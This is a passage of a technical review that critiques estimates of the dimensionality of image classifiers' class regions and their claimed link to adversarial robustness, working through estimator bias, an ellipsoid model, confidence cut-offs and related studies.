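PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

If k variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour method, which estimates dimension using only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. For each sample, the method divides the larger distance by the smaller. If the samples are locally spread evenly in d dimensions, the share of them with a ratio above μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, a quarter of the samples have a ratio above 2 in two dimensions, but only one in 1,024 does in ten dimensions. The method fits d to the observed ratios.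 For points on a circle it gives a dimension of 1, while the participation ratio gives 2.

### The estimates for 18 networks

| Network | Input dimensions | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio, class regions | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean training | 3,072 | 0% | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, network by Wong and colleagues | 3,072 | 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, by class | about 10 |
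| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | above 70% | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | not given | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ImageNet, clean training | 150,528 | 0% | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | not given | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The two-nearest-neighbour estimates have a narrower range. On CIFAR-10, they are at least 500 for the cleanly trained network, about 150 for the most robust networks, and 20 to 24 for natural images.

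Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, both estimates fall as robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues show this in plots and give no correlation coefficient. The network by Wong and colleagues lies between the extremes, so the trend is more than a split between clean and adversarial training. But the link is loose. That network has 43% accuracy under attack, yet its region for frogs has almost as high a participation ratio as the regions of a network with 0%. On ImageNet, the participation ratio follows the same trend across 13 networks and nine classes.

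CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, so Salvatore and colleagues define its regions differently, as the set of images whose similarity to a given caption is at least 0.6. Photographs that fit a simple caption typically score only about 0.3, so ordinary photographs fall outside the region for their own caption. A string of random letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", which suggests the estimate depends little on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

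Nearly all the samples look like noise, except for some from the most robust networks, in classes with the lowest participation ratios. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But the main directions of the robust networks' regions were barely more aligned with those of natural images than random directions would be. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a robust network need not sort images the way people do.

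### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with attack size, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in image space. The expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Two independent pixel values, each uniform between 0 and 1, differ by 1/6 in mean square, and in these directions the attacker has to remove the whole difference. The second term is the distance left to cover within the ellipsoid's own directions.

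For CIFAR-10 they drew the half-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, to match the estimated volume of a standard network's region. In their simulation the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only 11 at full dimension (R is 19.3 and √512 is 22.6) because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores the short axes. An exact calculation gives about 52.

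Real attacks are far smaller. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured ℓ2 distances from CIFAR-10 test images for two 50-layer networks, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially. The networks' accuracies place the 10% threshold between 0.1 and 0.25 for the clean-trained network and between 1 and 2 for the adversarially trained one.

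| Distance | Squared ℓ2 length | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Between two random images | 512 | 22.6 |
| Model, d = 250 | at least 470 | at least 21.7 |
| Model, full dimension | about 50 | about 7 |
| Largest change within ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3.0 | 1.74 |
| 10% threshold, adversarial training | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 10% threshold, clean training | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.1 to 0.25 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the trend but not its scale. Longer half-axes could remove the second term, leaving a squared distance of 2 for d = 3,060, but that is still at least 30 times too large for cleanly trained networks. For the most robust networks, no choice of half-axes can correct the scale, because the first term alone gives 470 when d is 250.

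The difference in target could explain only a small part of the mismatch. The model gives the distance to one chosen class, while an ordinary attack may end in any wrong class. On one of the datasets used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, forcing a chosen class took 3.8 times the squared distortion of an ordinary attack at a width of 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400.

A bigger problem is that the participation ratio is not a count of the directions in which a region has no thickness. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image passes the 0.9 cut-off, all images similar enough to it do too. Strictly speaking, then, every class region has the full 3,072 dimensions in both robust and standard networks.

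### The effect of starting from noise

The very high estimates for standard networks may mostly reflect the noise the samples start from. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction, and the variances that Salvatore and colleagues measured for standard networks cluster near 0.1. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same effect in measurements on transformers, where noise equal in all directions raises the participation ratio towards the full dimension.

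We can calculate what pure noise would give. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for the bias of the participation ratio. For N samples with every pixel observed, it reads

1/estimate ≈ 1/N + 1/true value.

A million images of pure noise would therefore give dimension estimates of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000. The other estimator's reported values are also close to those expected for noise. Distances between random images are nearly equal and roughly Gaussian, which implies estimates of about 450 for CIFAR-10 and 3,500 for ImageNet from a million noise images. The reported values are at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and at least 3,450 for full-size CLIP.

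So both estimators return about what they would have returned for the starting images, before gradient ascent. This still shows that a small change to almost any noise image makes the network confident of any class, but that is a fact about distance more than about dimension. If every run had started from the same grey image, the basic procedure would have ended at the same point every time, so the samples would have had no spread.

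This also weakens the second test that Salvatore and colleagues offer for their theory. They found that the squared distance from a noise image to the sample it led to was about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. When the ascent moves an image only slightly, the sample keeps the spread of the noise, so the participation ratio stays high. The sampling method therefore links the two quantities, whatever the shape of the region.

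A lower participation ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller region. Uniform noise on CIFAR-10 images has a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256. Adding a variance of 20 along each of ten directions raises the total to 456 but cuts the participation ratio from 3,072 to about 51. The samples spread more widely, and no direction loses variance. Supporting the claim that machines accept exponentially more images than people do requires an estimate of volume, which the participation ratio doesn't provide.

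The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because natural images are only a small part of what a person would accept as a cat. A photograph of a cat with faint noise added in any direction still shows a cat, so the set of images a person would accept as a cat also has full dimension.

To check the choice of starting point, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the ascent from natural images, aiming at the truck class. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to rank networks by distance, but Salvatore and colleagues report no dimensions from these runs. The distances are upper bounds, and for robust networks they are very loose. A squared distance of 600 is more than the average between two random images, while attacks with a squared length of at most 3 fool even the RobustBench leader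 on about a quarter of the test images. For some of the more robust networks, the ascent succeeded only with added noise or momentum, which can lengthen its path.

### Confidence cut-offs and sample size

Standard CIFAR-10 networks often classify real images with a confidence of 95% or more. Robust networks classify images correctly with a confidence of only 60% to 70%, so a typical photograph of a cat falls below the 0.9 cut-off and lies outside a robust network's region for cats. The cut-off therefore selects inputs with unusually high confidence for a robust network, but not for a standard one. This may partly explain why robust networks' samples sometimes look like real objects.

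The cut-off also makes the estimated dimension depend on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect the class a network predicts. In a two-class network with logits 1 apart, tripling them raises the confidence from 73% to 95%. The class region grows and its estimated dimension may change, but every minimal perturbation stays the same. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 80%, which is still between the typical confidence of robust networks (60% to 70%) and standard ones (often 85% or more). Rescaling the logits so that all the networks were equally confident on real images would make the comparison fairer.

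Sample size is less of a concern for the participation ratio. On CIFAR-10, the estimates levelled off before a million samples, and the formula of Chun and colleagues gives a negligible bias at a true value of 250. On ImageNet, the estimates levelled off for the robust networks but not for the standard one, so its estimate is too low.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimates kept growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, because the number needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues treat the estimates as lower bounds and point out that the networks kept the same order at every sample size. That makes the ranking more credible, but not the ratio between two networks' dimensions. The estimates may not be lower bounds, however. Facco and colleagues, who tested the method in up to 20 dimensions, found that it overestimates the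 dimension of data with sharp edges, and clipping pixel values creates such edges.

### An earlier result in the opposite direction

Two of the three researchers had already measured the dimension of class regions by another method, in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). The method uses the fact that, in D-dimensional space, two flat sets of dimensions a and b generally meet if a + b is at least D, as two planes do in ordinary space. Fort and colleagues cut image space with random flat slices through training images of other classes, and searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class with 50% probability. If slices of dimension s are just large enough for the search to succeed, the region has an effective dimension of D − s.

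For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices through real images gave a dimension of more than 3,000 for every class, so the high dimension of standard networks' regions does not depend entirely on starting from noise. Networks that were more robust to random noise and image corruptions such as blur had regions of higher dimension, as did networks trained on more images. Training on random labels lowered the dimension.

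The 2026 paper does not discuss this conflict. Both results could be right, because Fort and colleagues did not compare how well networks resist adversarial attacks, and a network can handle random noise well and still fail against a chosen perturbation. The slices also measure how wide a region looks from a given starting image, rather than how evenly a set of samples is spread. At the least, the claim that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions does not hold for every kind of robustness and every measure of dimension.

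### Counting short directions around real images

Paiton and colleagues avoid both the noise and the confidence cut-off. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's classification, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker may use only the first direction or only the tenth.

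| ℓ2 size | Clean training, first | Clean training, tenth | Adversarial training, first | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

The network trained on clean images still misclassifies most images after a perturbation of 0.25 in the tenth direction. The search found 50 directions for every image and stopped there only to save computation. A linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine such directions, since any further perpendicular move would run parallel to all its boundaries. The boundaries of these networks must therefore bend around the image.

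Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away in all these directions and made it flatter, and it had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture. This supports a modest version of the dimensional hypothesis, in which robust networks have fewer directions in which a short perturbation succeeds. But fifty directions out of 3,072 are too few to show whether a class region fills image space, and the comparison is again between networks that were trained differently.

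### Changing the geometry through training

Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without the lower dimension causing the robustness. To test this, someone would have to train networks to have lower-dimensional class regions and then attack them. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that training could reduce the dimension, but they did not try it, and nobody else seems to have either.

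The closest experiment is *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025. Ren and colleagues train a network one layer at a time. Besides the usual classification loss, each layer has a penalty

| d_F / d_B − α |,

where d_F measures the distances between hidden representations of inputs from different classes, d_B measures those within a class, and α is a target slightly above 1. On MNIST and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, networks with three hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the same architecture with ordinary training. The variance of the hidden representations also became concentrated in fewer directions from layer to layer.

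This intervention changes the geometry of the hidden layers, but compact hidden representations do not imply a low-dimensional class region. For example, a network that reduces each image to its average brightness has a one-dimensional hidden representation, while the set of all bright images has as many dimensions as there are pixels. The attacks were also weak, consisting of a single gradient step and random noise. The networks use tanh neurons, and their gradients nearly vanish for large inputs, which can stall a one-step attack.
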